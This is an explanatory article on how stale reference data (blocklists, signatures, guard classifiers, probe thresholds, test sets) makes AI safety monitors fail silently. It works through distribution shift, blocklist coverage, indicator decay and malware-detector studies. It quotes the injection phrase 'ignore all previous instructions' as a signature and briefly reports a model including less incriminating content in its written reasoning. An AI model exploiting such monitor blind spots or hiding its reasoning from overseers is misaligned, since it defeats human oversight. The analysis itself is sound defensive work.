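# Stale reference data in AI monitoring and control pipelines

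## What reference data is and how it becomes stale

In AI monitoring, reference data is the stored material that a monitor compares new behaviour against. A monitor is any software that checks users' requests to a model, the model's answers, or its use of tools. Its reference data may be a list of forbidden web addresses, a file of text patterns, the labelled examples used to train a classifier, the prompts used to set an alarm level, or the test cases that the whole system had to pass before launch. The data is stale when it no longer matches what the monitor has to judge, because needed entries are missing or old entries are wrong. A refresh is any change that brings the data up to date, such as adding, removing or relabelling entries, retraining a classifier, or setting an alarm level again.

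Computer security has had this problem for decades. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) compares the detectors that guard language models to antivirus software, which is meant to stop known attacks and, with luck, some new ones. The paper's attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

### One request, five references

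Suppose a small company sells an AI agent that handles purchasing for restaurants. A customer uploads a photographed invoice and asks the agent to look up the supplier's website, check the prices and prepare the payment. The agent is a language model with a browser and access to the customer's accounts. The company has put several layers of monitoring around the agent, as the large developers do.

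Before the supplier's page loads, a program looks up its address in a blocklist, a list of exact items that the service refuses or flags. An address that differs from a listed one by a single letter passes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a restriction of this general sort, which keeps the company's agent away from certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities.

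The pipeline then compares the invoice and the text of the page with signatures, which are stored patterns or fingerprints of known bad content. For an image, the fingerprint is usually a hash, a short code computed from the file. Anthropic, for example, checks hashes of uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). For text, a signature might be a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions", which often marks a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in a page to take over the agent reading it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested a scanner built on YARA, a pattern language from malware research, alongside scanners that use trained classifiers. Some signatures still match content that has changed slightly, but all of them require that someone has seen the content before and stored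 it.

The next stage is a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. It learned its rules from, say, 50,000 labelled examples that the company collected up to last spring. Those examples are its reference data, even though the classifier never looks them up. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes GuardChain, a pipeline with a similar order. A pattern filter acts in under a millisecond, a small classifier handles the prompts the filter cannot settle, and a larger model receives only those on which the small classifier's confidence is within 0.15 of its decision boundary.

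While the agent works, an activation probe, which is a small classifier, reads the language model's internal states instead of its text. The probe produces a score for each item, and the monitor flags any item that scores at or above a threshold someone has chosen. To set the threshold, the purchasing company's engineer ran 10,000 stored harmless prompts through the probe and picked a value that 100 of the scores reached. This gives a 1% false alarm rate on those prompts with that version of the model.

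Developers set thresholds in different ways. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) chose thresholds on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted sum of both kinds of error, with false alarms weighted most heavily. Its findings informed the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models. OpenAI instead set the threshold for its biology classifier to catch at least 95% of biology conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calibrates over whole sessions, because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. Each of these choices depends on stored data collected in the past.

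The remaining reference is the test set, a collection of labelled harmful and harmless cases. The company used it before launch to check that the monitoring reached a required score, and the customer's request is never compared with it. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), OpenAI reports that its layered monitors caught 94.8% of the relevant biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in such a set, which mixes borderline examples from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples. Those figures describe performance on that set, so they won't change if a new kind of attack appears next month.

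### Missing entries and obsolete ones

A blocklist of web addresses can become stale in two ways. It can lack an entry for a new threat, so an agent opens a page at an address a fraudster registered this morning. It can also keep an obsolete entry, so the agent refuses to order bread from a bakery whose address hosted a scam two years ago. Adding more entries helps with new threats but doesn't remove obsolete ones, and hasty additions block more harmless sites.

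Signatures fail in the same two ways. A reworded injection doesn't match the stored phrase, while a staff training document that quotes the old phrase triggers an alert. A guard classifier's entries are harder to identify, but it fails in a similar way. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that specialised filters flag content with the structure of known jailbreaks and miss harmful content in unfamiliar formats. In the same tests, a frontier language model simply instructed to sort harmful prompts from harmless ones outperformed every specialised product. So detectors depend on a narrow set of stored examples to different degrees, and broader models may suffer less from this.

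A threshold has no entries itself but is set using a collection of prompts, and it can become too strict or too lenient. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, say that a guard "fails closed" when the share of harmless prompts it flags at least doubles, and "fails open" when that share drops to half or less. Failing closed annoys customers, while failing open leaves the guard more permissive than its operators intended.

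A stale test set does damage indirectly, because the other references score well on it and so stay in use. It doesn't itself block anyone or let anyone through. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its recent models scored close to perfectly on one of its older test sets, that the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety, and that the company planned to stop publishing the results.

Reference data can also lack harmless examples, which leads the monitor to raise false alarms rather than miss harm, and this matters for agents. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured a prompt-injection detector, ProtectAI v2, that flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. The most likely explanation is that the detector's harmless examples included little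 text of this kind, though the error rates alone cannot prove it. If so, reference data can be stale on the day of launch because its makers collected it from chats or web pages and the product is an agent.

### What moves

Attackers are the only part of a monitor's surroundings that changes because of the monitor. They have reason to try another attack when one is blocked, and successful attacks spread. Piet and colleagues used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. A detector trained only on the first month of their data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% after nine months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over eight months and describes how malicious use changed after its three reports of 2025. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards,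 an example of a refresh driven by investigation.

Ordinary users' requests change over time, even though these users aren't trying to evade detection, so the stored harmless prompts stop resembling new ones. The restaurants begin to write in Portuguese, paste in forty-page leases, or ask the agent for help with a spreadsheet macro that looks like a cyberattack to a pattern filter. Piet and colleagues expect requests to change as people grow used to what language models can do. Agents' tools also change, and they differ between organisations, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) points out.

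The monitored model changes when its supplier releases a new version. Users may behave exactly as before, but the probe now reads internal states that were not in its training data. For this reason, OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. A monitor that reads text is also somewhat exposed to model changes. For example, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

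### Counting the errors

Three rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, so these two rates add up to 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

Say the purchasing service receives 1,000,000 prompts a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. As attackers change their methods, the true-positive rate falls from 99% to 94%, while the false-positive rate stays at 1%.

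| | Fresh reference data (true-positive rate 99%) | Stale reference data (true-positive rate 94%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 990 | 940 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 10 | 60 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Harmless prompts passed | 989,010 | 989,010 |
| All alarms | 10,980 | 10,930 |

Six times as many harmful prompts now get through, but the number of alarms has dropped by less than half a percent. An operator watching a chart of alarms would not notice this drop. If each harmless prompt has an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, the monthly count of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 100, which is twice the size of the drop.

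The cause is the base rate, the share of all prompts that are harmful. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on it directly. With π for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, Abbasi and colleagues write it as

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

With π at 0.001, the fresh monitor has a precision of 0.090, about ten false alarms for every true one. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, a real detector of hijacked agents had a lower precision, 0.076, even though 2% of sessions contained an attack. They also audited eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. Precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in a service where harm is rare.

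Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but misleading for monitoring a deployed one. For example, if three harmless prompts score 10, 20 and 30, two harmful ones score 60 and 90, and the threshold is 50, the AUROC is 1 and there are no false alarms. If every score then rises by 30, the AUROC is still 1, but two of the three harmless prompts now reach the threshold.

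Shire and Kim saw this happen with real models. After one model update, the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. At the purchasing service, that rate would mean about 151,000 false alarms a month, and customers would complain within hours. Missed harm can keep increasing without prompting complaints like these.

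### Why the failure is silent

A stale monitor still computes a score for each prompt and returns it on time, so dashboards that measure speed and availability show no problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes this as a general property of systems that learn from data, which can return technically valid responses while their quality falls. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) notes that a safety classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until correct labels arrive, which in production typically does not happen in real time.

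Label delay is the time between an event and the arrival of its correct label. For example, a restaurant owner may not discover a fraudulent payment until they read the bank statement weeks later. Many harmful answers are never discovered. Naveed and colleagues also list the monitor's own interventions among the reasons why labels are unavailable. Once the service blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it would have been fraud.

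Operators have other numbers, such as the share of requests that a guard allows or blocks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) treats these as a way to pick cases for investigation and warns that they are not estimates of the error rates, which require examples with known labels. Those labels are hard to buy because missed harmful prompts are rare. In the stale column of the table, 60 of the 989,070 prompts that passed are harmful. If the company paid people to read 10,000 randomly chosen passed prompts each month, they would find an average of 0.6 harmful ones, compared with 0.1 before the decline. In most months they would find none in either case.

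An automatic check on the distribution of scores takes less work, but it needs another piece of reference data. Leong's check compares recent scores with a frozen sample of earlier ones. On mixed traffic, its false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless he recalibrated it on representative traffic.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, including which changes no check without labels could catch, but not how often those assumptions hold. Time-ordered tests on archived data, in which every training example is older than every test example, measure a rate of decay, but only for the archive's mixture of traffic. Piet and colleagues could not use model providers' private traffic, so they simulated the daily arrival of many jailbreaks by sampling from an archived website in proportion to votes. Controlled experiments change one thing at a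 time and can therefore identify a cause, but the size of the effect depends on the change the experimenter chose. Leong, for example, compares mostly harmful prompts with a harmless reference and says that this does not measure a loss of accuracy. Measurements of systems in use have the real traffic but usually lack correct labels, and they are scarce. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, Naveed and colleagues found nine that evaluated it in live production and 45 with no formal evaluation. Case reports show that a failure can happen and how, but not how often, because a case becomes public only after somebody notices it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which includes only incidents that somebody found, reports that in 19 of 36 no alert fired and people found the problem through audits, manual review or complaints.

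## Theory of how references lose value

A joint distribution, P(X, Y), describes the traffic a monitor receives. It gives the probability of each combination of an input X, such as a prompt or a web address, and its correct label Y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution that the reference data came from and that of the traffic the monitor receives now.

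### Which part of the traffic changes

There are two equivalent ways to split the joint distribution, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses to sort the kinds of shift:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y).

P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y | X) is the probability that a given input is harmful. P(Y) is the base rate, and P(X | Y) describes what harmful and harmless inputs look like.

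In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. This happens when the restaurants begin to write in Portuguese. A request that was harmless last year is still harmless, but the mixture of requests is new. Suppose the guard classifier flags 1% of harmless English prompts and 8% of harmless Portuguese ones, because it learned from few Portuguese examples. When Portuguese grows from 2% to 30% of the harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate rises from 1.14% to 3.1%, even though the rate for each language is unchanged.

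In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when more attackers use the same methods as before. The true-positive rate depends only on what harmful inputs look like, and the false-positive rate only on what harmless inputs look like, so neither changes, but precision rises with the base rate. For the purchasing service's fresh monitor, a tenfold rise in the base rate increases precision from 9% to 50%. A classifier that outputs probabilities will then underestimate the probability of harm, but an operator who knows the new base rate can easily correct this. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes an adjustment by Bayes' theorem, which in this case multiplies each prompt's odds of being harmful by about ten.

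Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input should now get a different label. The bakery whose address once hosted a scam is an example. Reweighting old examples doesn't help because the old data doesn't show how the relationship between address and label has changed, so somebody has to look at the site again.

Usage varies between fields. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of malware detectors, uses "concept drift" for distribution shift in general and "time decay" for the loss of performance it causes. The type of shift also depends on what the monitor reads. A blocklist reads only the bakery's address, so the change from scam to bakery is concept drift. For a classifier that reads the page itself, the change is covariate shift, because scam pages are still scams and bakery pages are still harmless, and only their frequencies have changed.

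Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. For example, a new style of jailbreak alters what harmful prompts look like and may also make them more common. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that other researchers have criticised the pure cases as insufficient for common tasks, and develops a model that covers both covariate and label shift.

Without labels, an operator may not be able to tell which change has happened. Suppose a signature looks for one suspicious phrase. In a labelled sample of 1,000 prompts, 100 were harmful and 80 of those contained the phrase, as did 90 of the 900 harmless ones, which makes 170 matches. A later sample of 1,000 has no labels and produces 240 matches. Here are three explanations that fit:

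| What changed | Harmful prompts among the 240 matches | Harmful prompts missed | All harmful prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More attacks of the old kind (label shift) | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| More prompts with the phrase, each as risky as before (covariate shift) | 113 | 18 | 131 |
| 70 more harmless documents quote the phrase (concept drift) | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The first explanation requires urgent work on the missed attacks, while the last requires reducing false alarms. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that the first two are hard to separate in general, because under the paper's assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. A monitor that reads many features can sometimes rule out label shift, which requires the features of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts to each keep their old distribution. Covariate shift, however,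 is compatible with almost any change in the inputs. The score alarm that Leong tested cannot distinguish the two either, since it responds both to a new mix of harmful and harmless prompts and to new wording.

### How much harm a blocklist can prevent

Blocklists are simple enough to allow a full calculation. Suppose that bad sites have exponentially distributed lifetimes with mean m, and that the list's maintainers add each site after a delay d. A site then has the same chance of disappearing in the next hour however old it is, and the probability that it is still up at age t is e^(−t/m).

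The average site is live for a time m. Its average live time after listing is the area under the curve e^(−t/m) from d onwards, which is m × e^(−d/m). Sites that die before they reach the list count as zero in this average. Dividing by m gives the share of live time that the list covers:

coverage = e^(−d/m).

If m is 20 hours and d is 10 hours, the coverage is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Halving the delay to 5 hours would raise it to 78%.

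Many programs keep a local copy of the list and fetch a new one every R. An entry joins the master list at a random point in this cycle, so the program gets it after a further wait of anything from 0 to R. Averaging e^(−u/m) over all waits u in that range gives a second factor:

coverage = e^(−d/m) × (m/R) × (1 − e^(−R/m)).

For sites that last 20 hours, fetching the list every 30 minutes reduces coverage by less than one percentage point. The loss is far larger for short-lived sites. If m is 10 minutes, R is 30 minutes and the maintainers list every site instantly, coverage is one third of (1 − e^(−3)), or 32%. With an hourly fetch, it is 17%. These lifetimes and fetch intervals are similar to those that Li and Bawa (2024) reported for Google's browser in *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*. Its local list updated every 30 to 60 minutes, while the average malicious site existed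 for less than 10 minutes.

### Testing the assumptions

A phishing site's live time is a good proxy for harm only if victims arrive evenly over that time. Many phishing pages load logos or scripts from the company they imitate, and *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a year of these requests to a large financial company to time victims' visits. On average, the first victim came 8 hours 44 minutes before anti-phishing services detected the attack, and the last came 12 hours 26 minutes after. If victims had arrived evenly, 41% would have come before detection, but 63% did.

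Part of this gap exists because browser warnings and spam filters reduced the number of victims after detection. The comparison therefore exaggerates how early people would visit a site that nobody blocked. The largest tenth of attacks drew 89% of victims, so the delay for a few large sites matters much more than the delay for a typical one.

The formula can also account for victims who tend to arrive early in a site's life. If the flow of victims to a live site falls with the site's age t as e^(−t/a), the share of victims who come after listing is e^(−d(1/m + 1/a)). If a is also 20 hours, coverage in the first example drops from 61% to 37%.

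An exponential distribution also fits site lifetimes poorly. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) found that sites lasted a mean of 54 hours after reporting but a median of only 5.5 hours, whereas an exponential distribution with that mean has a median of about 37 hours. Most sites disappear quickly, but a few last for weeks. Suppose 90% of sites come from a group with a mean life of 5 hours and 10% from a group with a mean of 155 hours. The overall mean is still 20 hours. With a 10-hour delay, the list now covers 76% of live time but catches only 22% of sites before they disappear, and a maintainer could truthfully publish either number.

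The delay varies too. If maintainers list half of the sites immediately and the other half after 20 hours, the average delay is still 10 hours but coverage is 68%, because the immediate listings add more coverage than the late ones lose.

In the second example, the formula gives a much larger gain than Google itself forecast. Replacing the local list with real-time checks removes the fetch interval, which in the formula roughly triples coverage, from 32% to 100%. Li and Bawa expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts. A listing delay cannot explain the difference, because in the formula it lowers coverage by the same factor with and without real-time checks. A 25% gain would fit sites that live for a little over an hour, if the list updates every 30 minutes. The most likely explanation is that attempts concentrate on the longer-lived sites, so the average site's lifetime is a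 poor guide to how many attempts the list blocks.

### Expiry scores

Coverage concerns missing entries. For obsolete ones, an operator needs a rule for deciding when to stop trusting an entry, and one widely used rule comes from MISP, an open-source platform on which organisations share indicators of compromise. These are items such as network addresses or file hashes that suggest an intrusion. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, proposed a score that falls with time:

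score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ)).

The base score, from 0 to 100, is the user's initial trust in the entry. The proposal calculates it from the entry's confidence tags and trust in whoever supplied the entry. In an example from MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019), two equally weighted tags worth 100 and 75 give a base score of 87.5. The variable t is the time since someone last reported seeing the indicator, which MISP calls a sighting. The lifetime τ is the age at which the score reaches zero. The decay speed δ sets the shape of the curve. At δ = 1 the score falls in a straight line, below 1 the fall speeds up over time, and above 1 it slows down. Users also choose a threshold below which the entry counts as expired. It is 30 in the example settings of CIRCL's *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024), slides from the Luxembourg incident-response centre that helps develop the platform.

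The formula gives the base score at t = 0 and zero at t = τ, as its designers intended, but their worked example contains a mistake. It gives the address of a hacked web server a base score of 80, a lifetime of 168 hours and δ = 0.55, and states that the score halves after 48 hours. With those values, (48/168)^(1/0.55) is 0.10, so the score at 48 hours is about 72, and it halves only after 115 hours. Halving at 48 hours requires δ = 1.81. Since 1/1.81 is 0.55, the example prints the exponent 1/δ in place of δ.

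| Hours since last sighting | Score with δ = 0.55 | Score with δ = 1.81 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 24 | 78 | 53 |
| 48 | 72 | 40 |
| 96 | 51 | 21 |
| 144 | 20 | 7 |
| 168 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 30, the entry expires after about 130 hours in one column and 72 in the other, so anyone who copies the printed value keeps the entry more than two days longer than the example implies. Still, the slower curve is closer to the paper's reasoning that an address should lose little value in its first hours, while the attackers are probably still using it.

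Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, estimated the parameters from 583,783 phishing addresses. They left out long-lived addresses, set τ at 120 hours and wanted the score to halve at 72 hours. This requires δ = 0.74, but they printed about 1.3, which is again close to the reciprocal of the required value. In a two-month simulation of the rule, about 60% of removals were correct and 40% were premature. If the simulation used the printed δ, scores fell faster than the data justified, which may explain some of the premature removals.

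A larger weakness is that sightings are scarce. In January 2018, the community that Iklody and colleagues describe had shared 1,048,405 indicators and recorded 10,219 sightings, so at most about 1 indicator in 100 had one. For the rest, the score depended only on age. Each sighting also resets the score to its base value, and detection systems can report sightings automatically. If such a system counts every match as a sighting, an obsolete entry's score can keep resetting, as it would each time someone tried to order from the bakery. False-positive reports should counteract this, but in 2024 CIRCL still listed lowering the score in response to them as a future improvement.

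### Blocking changes what attackers do

The calculations so far leave out attackers' reactions to being blocked. Iklody and colleagues describe the usual sequence for a network address. As more organisations learn of the address and block it, the attack stops working and the attackers move to another address, which is not yet on the list. The internet provider may then give the old address to an innocent customer, whom the list continues to block because its entry is obsolete.

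The effect on a filter's accuracy can be large. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks by method A and 20% by method B, and that 95% of attackers use A. The true-positive rate is 95%. Once the filter begins to block attacks, some users of A try B, find that it works and tell others. When attackers use the two methods equally, the true-positive rate falls to 60%, even though the filter still catches 99% of A and 20% of B. If the operator had only logged matches instead of blocking them, attackers would have had less reason to switch, and the measured rate might have stayed near 95%.

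Tests on archived data may understate how quickly a filter would decay in use. The attackers in an archive were responding to the filters that existed at the time, and they could not respond to the one a researcher is testing now.

Expiry dates are hard to set because an entry that has matched nothing for a year may be obsolete, or it may be the reason nobody uses the method any more. A score based on sightings can't distinguish these cases, and removing the entry in the second case could bring the attack back. Age is better evidence that an address is obsolete than that a signature is, because attackers rarely need to reuse an address but may return to a convenient method.

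### The attacker's cost of change

If attackers move when a defender blocks them, references that are harder to escape should last longer. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble attackers have when defenders can detect and block each kind, from file hashes at the bottom to tactics and techniques at the top. The last column of the table adds how an entry of each kind could become obsolete.

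| Reference, cheapest to escape first | What the attacker has to do | How the entry could become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact file hash | Change a single bit of the file | Hardly ever, unless the original label was a mistake |
| Network address | Switch to another address or a proxy | The provider reassigns it |
| Domain name | Register and host a new one, which may take a day or two to work everywhere | The owner cleans up the site or sells the name |
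| Distinctive trace, such as an odd browser identifier | Work out what gave the attack away and fix it | Harmless software leaves the same trace |
| Tool | Find or build a replacement and learn to use it | Legitimate users adopt the tool |
| Technique | Learn a new way of working | Ordinary work starts to look similar |

In the purchasing service, the signature "ignore all previous instructions" belongs near the bottom, since an attacker can reword the sentence in seconds. A rule that holds any payment to a bank account the restaurant has never used is near the top, because a fraudster would need a different way of being paid to get around it. The rule will also delay every honest new supplier, and the ranking doesn't account for that delay. Bianco calls hashes the most accurate indicators available, but they are so easy to escape that they are often not worth tracking.

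Bianco also treats the levels as approximate. He groups fuzzy hashes, which still match after small changes to a file, with tools, and he notes that an attacker may find a distinctive trace trivial to fix.

Data on real attackers depart further from the ranking. SANS Institute's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025) compared indicators from three state-linked hacking groups and found that file hashes outlasted domain names in all three. For the Chinese group APT10, domains lasted 591 days on average and hashes 3,140. The measure favours hashes because it runs from the first to the last time anyone submitted the file to VirusTotal, a public scanning service. A researcher may submit an old file years after attackers have stopped using it. But the result is also a reminder that attackers don't change everything that is easy to change, and they have no reason to change hashes if few of their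 targets check them.

The groups also differed from one another. Half of the Russian group APT29's domains lasted no more than 40 days, so a single lifetime for all domains would suit neither group. When the study adjusted MISP's formula for the attacker, the score of an 18-day-old APT29 domain fell from 64 to about 3. The samples were small, at 30 to 91 domains per group, and the study left out network addresses because their lifetimes were too short and erratic.

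All of these models take the speed of change as an input rather than deriving it. If bad sites live for 5 hours on average instead of 20, a 10-hour listing delay gives 14% coverage instead of 61%. That lifetime, τ in an expiry score, and the time attackers need to abandon a blocked method all have to be estimated from dated records of real traffic.

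## Tests of malware and fraud detectors over time

Security researchers have dated records of this kind for Android malware. AndroZoo, a public archive at the University of Luxembourg, holds millions of apps. It dates each one and, for most, records how many antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag it. A researcher can train a detector on one year's apps, freeze it and test it on apps from later years. These detectors share a weakness with an AI company's guard classifier because both learn from stored examples and face people who keep changing their methods.

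### Why shuffled tests hide decay

Many researchers used to test malware detectors with ten-fold cross-validation. They pooled apps from several years, shuffled them and split the pool into ten parts. They trained on nine parts, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. This method is sound for data that doesn't change over time.

Malware changes over time, and it comes in families of near-copies. Suppose a family of 50 apps first appears in November 2016. If the data is shuffled before it is split, about 45 of them are in the training data when the other five are in the test data, so the detector only has to recognise near-copies of apps it was trained on. A detector that a company installed in October would have been trained on none of the 50.

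Pendlebury and colleagues built TESSERACT, a testing framework, to prevent this error and two others. It requires every training app to be older than every test app, and the harmless and malicious apps in each test month to come from the same period. If the malware dates from 2014 and the harmless apps from 2016, a detector can score well based only on whether an app uses functions that Android added in 2015.

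Finally, the share of malware in the test data has to match the share in real use. The study settled on 10% for Android, after comparing estimates that ran from 6% to 18.8%. The share matters because most malware studies report an F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

A detector that flags 90% of malware and 10% of harmless apps has a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.64 if 10% of the test apps are malware. If 90% are malware, the same detector has a precision of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.94.

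### Area under time

To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, the framework condenses a series of monthly scores into one number, the area under time, or AUT. With f(1) to f(N) as the scores for N months, it averages each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results:

AUT = [(f(1) + f(2))/2 + (f(2) + f(3))/2 + … + (f(N−1) + f(N))/2] / (N − 1).

If a detector's F1 is 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40 in four successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.875, 0.725 and 0.50. Their sum is 2.10, and dividing it by 3 gives an AUT of 0.70.

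A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT, and so would one whose scores rose from 0.40 to 0.90. AUT therefore measures average performance over a period, so an operator who wants to know when to retrain still needs the monthly scores.

### How far the published results fell

In 2018, Pendlebury's group applied these rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, training two well-known detectors on the first year and testing them on the next two years. Drebin looks for features such as requested permissions and web addresses in the code, while MaMaDroid models the order in which an app's functions call one another. The table gives their F1 scores when the training and test data have the same share of malware.

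| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shuffled, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Time-ordered, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row shows that putting the data in date order is not enough. With 90% malware, a program that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.95, so scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are almost useless for measuring decay. MaMaDroid's original paper reported scores of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware.

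Combining harmless apps from one period with malicious apps from another can make a detector's score too high or too low. Drebin scored 0.77 instead of 0.58 in this study, but 0.30 instead of 0.47 in a later study with more data.

Nearly all of MaMaDroid's errors over the two test years were missed malware. It missed 5,689 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 274 harmless ones.

In 2024, Pendlebury and colleagues extended the study to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They dropped MaMaDroid and compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that reads the same features. In shuffled tests, Drebin and DeepDrebin had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49.

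| Test year | Drebin (AUT) | DeepDrebin (AUT) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The first study had found the neural network more durable, but that advantage disappeared in the longer test. The results also don't fit a single decay rate. Drebin's AUT stayed between 0.74 and 0.75 for the first three quarters, so a company that ran a nine-month trial would have concluded that the detector didn't age. It then fell to 0.31 early in the third year, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth, and ended at 0.14 in the last three months.

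The extension also examined malware in Windows programs and PDF files, where it found the drift less pronounced.

### What ages inside a detector

Drebin is simple enough for researchers to trace the cause. It gives each feature a weight and flags an app if the weights of the app's features add up to zero or more. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each feature's weight by the rate at which the feature is becoming more or less common in malware. For example, if a feature has a weight of 2 and the share of malware containing it drops from 40% to 37% in a month, that change lowers the average malware score by 0.06.

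They extracted 465,608 features from the 2018 study's apps. Only about 100 of these caused most of the decay. Some had indicated malware, but malware authors were abandoning them. Others, mostly common web addresses, had indicated harmless apps but had begun to turn up in malware.

The average score of malware gradually fell, dropping below zero after ten months. The average score of harmless apps hardly moved, which explains why false alarms stayed rare. These results also suggest a simple partial remedy, which Angioni and colleagues tried. They capped the weights of the unstable features during training, and the resulting detector's performance declined less over time.

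### A longer archive

The TESSERACT tests end in 2018. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which AndroZoo had no usable entries. About 37% of the apps are malware, including 1,380 families and about 150,000 apps that belong to no known family. New families keep appearing. For example, 259 of the 635 families in the 2019 data had not appeared in earlier years.

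The paper trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for a same-period test. Two, LightGBM and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, the third is a neural network, and the fourth is a linear classifier of the same type as Drebin. The "near" test covers 2016 and 2017, and the "far" test 2018 to 2025.

| Detector | F1, same period | F1, near | F1, far | Malware missed, far |
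|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LightGBM | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 64% |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 64% |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 68% |
| Linear classifier | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 70% |

In the same-period test, LightGBM missed only 1.7% of malware. Its false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% in the far test, so an operator watching for false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

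The near average combines results from before and after a sudden drop. LightGBM's results for the two years vary so widely that its F1 must have been close to 0.9 in 2016 and only about 0.3 in 2017. All four detectors then did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2018, although the training data was older by then. Old methods can come back, so age alone is a poor guide to how stale a training set is.

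Some of the late decline in the far F1 scores comes from the archive's composition. The archive has 41,648 malicious apps for 2022 but only 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025. A detector that catches 36% of malware and flags 1.3% of harmless apps, as LightGBM did on average in the far test, would have an F1 of 0.52 in a year with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. With the 2025 mixture, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.03. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on the mixture, so it is the better measure here, though the 2025 figure is very imprecise because it is based on only 23 malicious apps.

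The early scores are probably too high because malware made up about half of the data in 2013 and 2014. At 10% malware, LightGBM's same-period F1 would be about 0.88 instead of 0.97. The same-period test also breaks the rule that training data should predate test data, since the detectors trained on apps from 2014 before they classified apps from December 2013.

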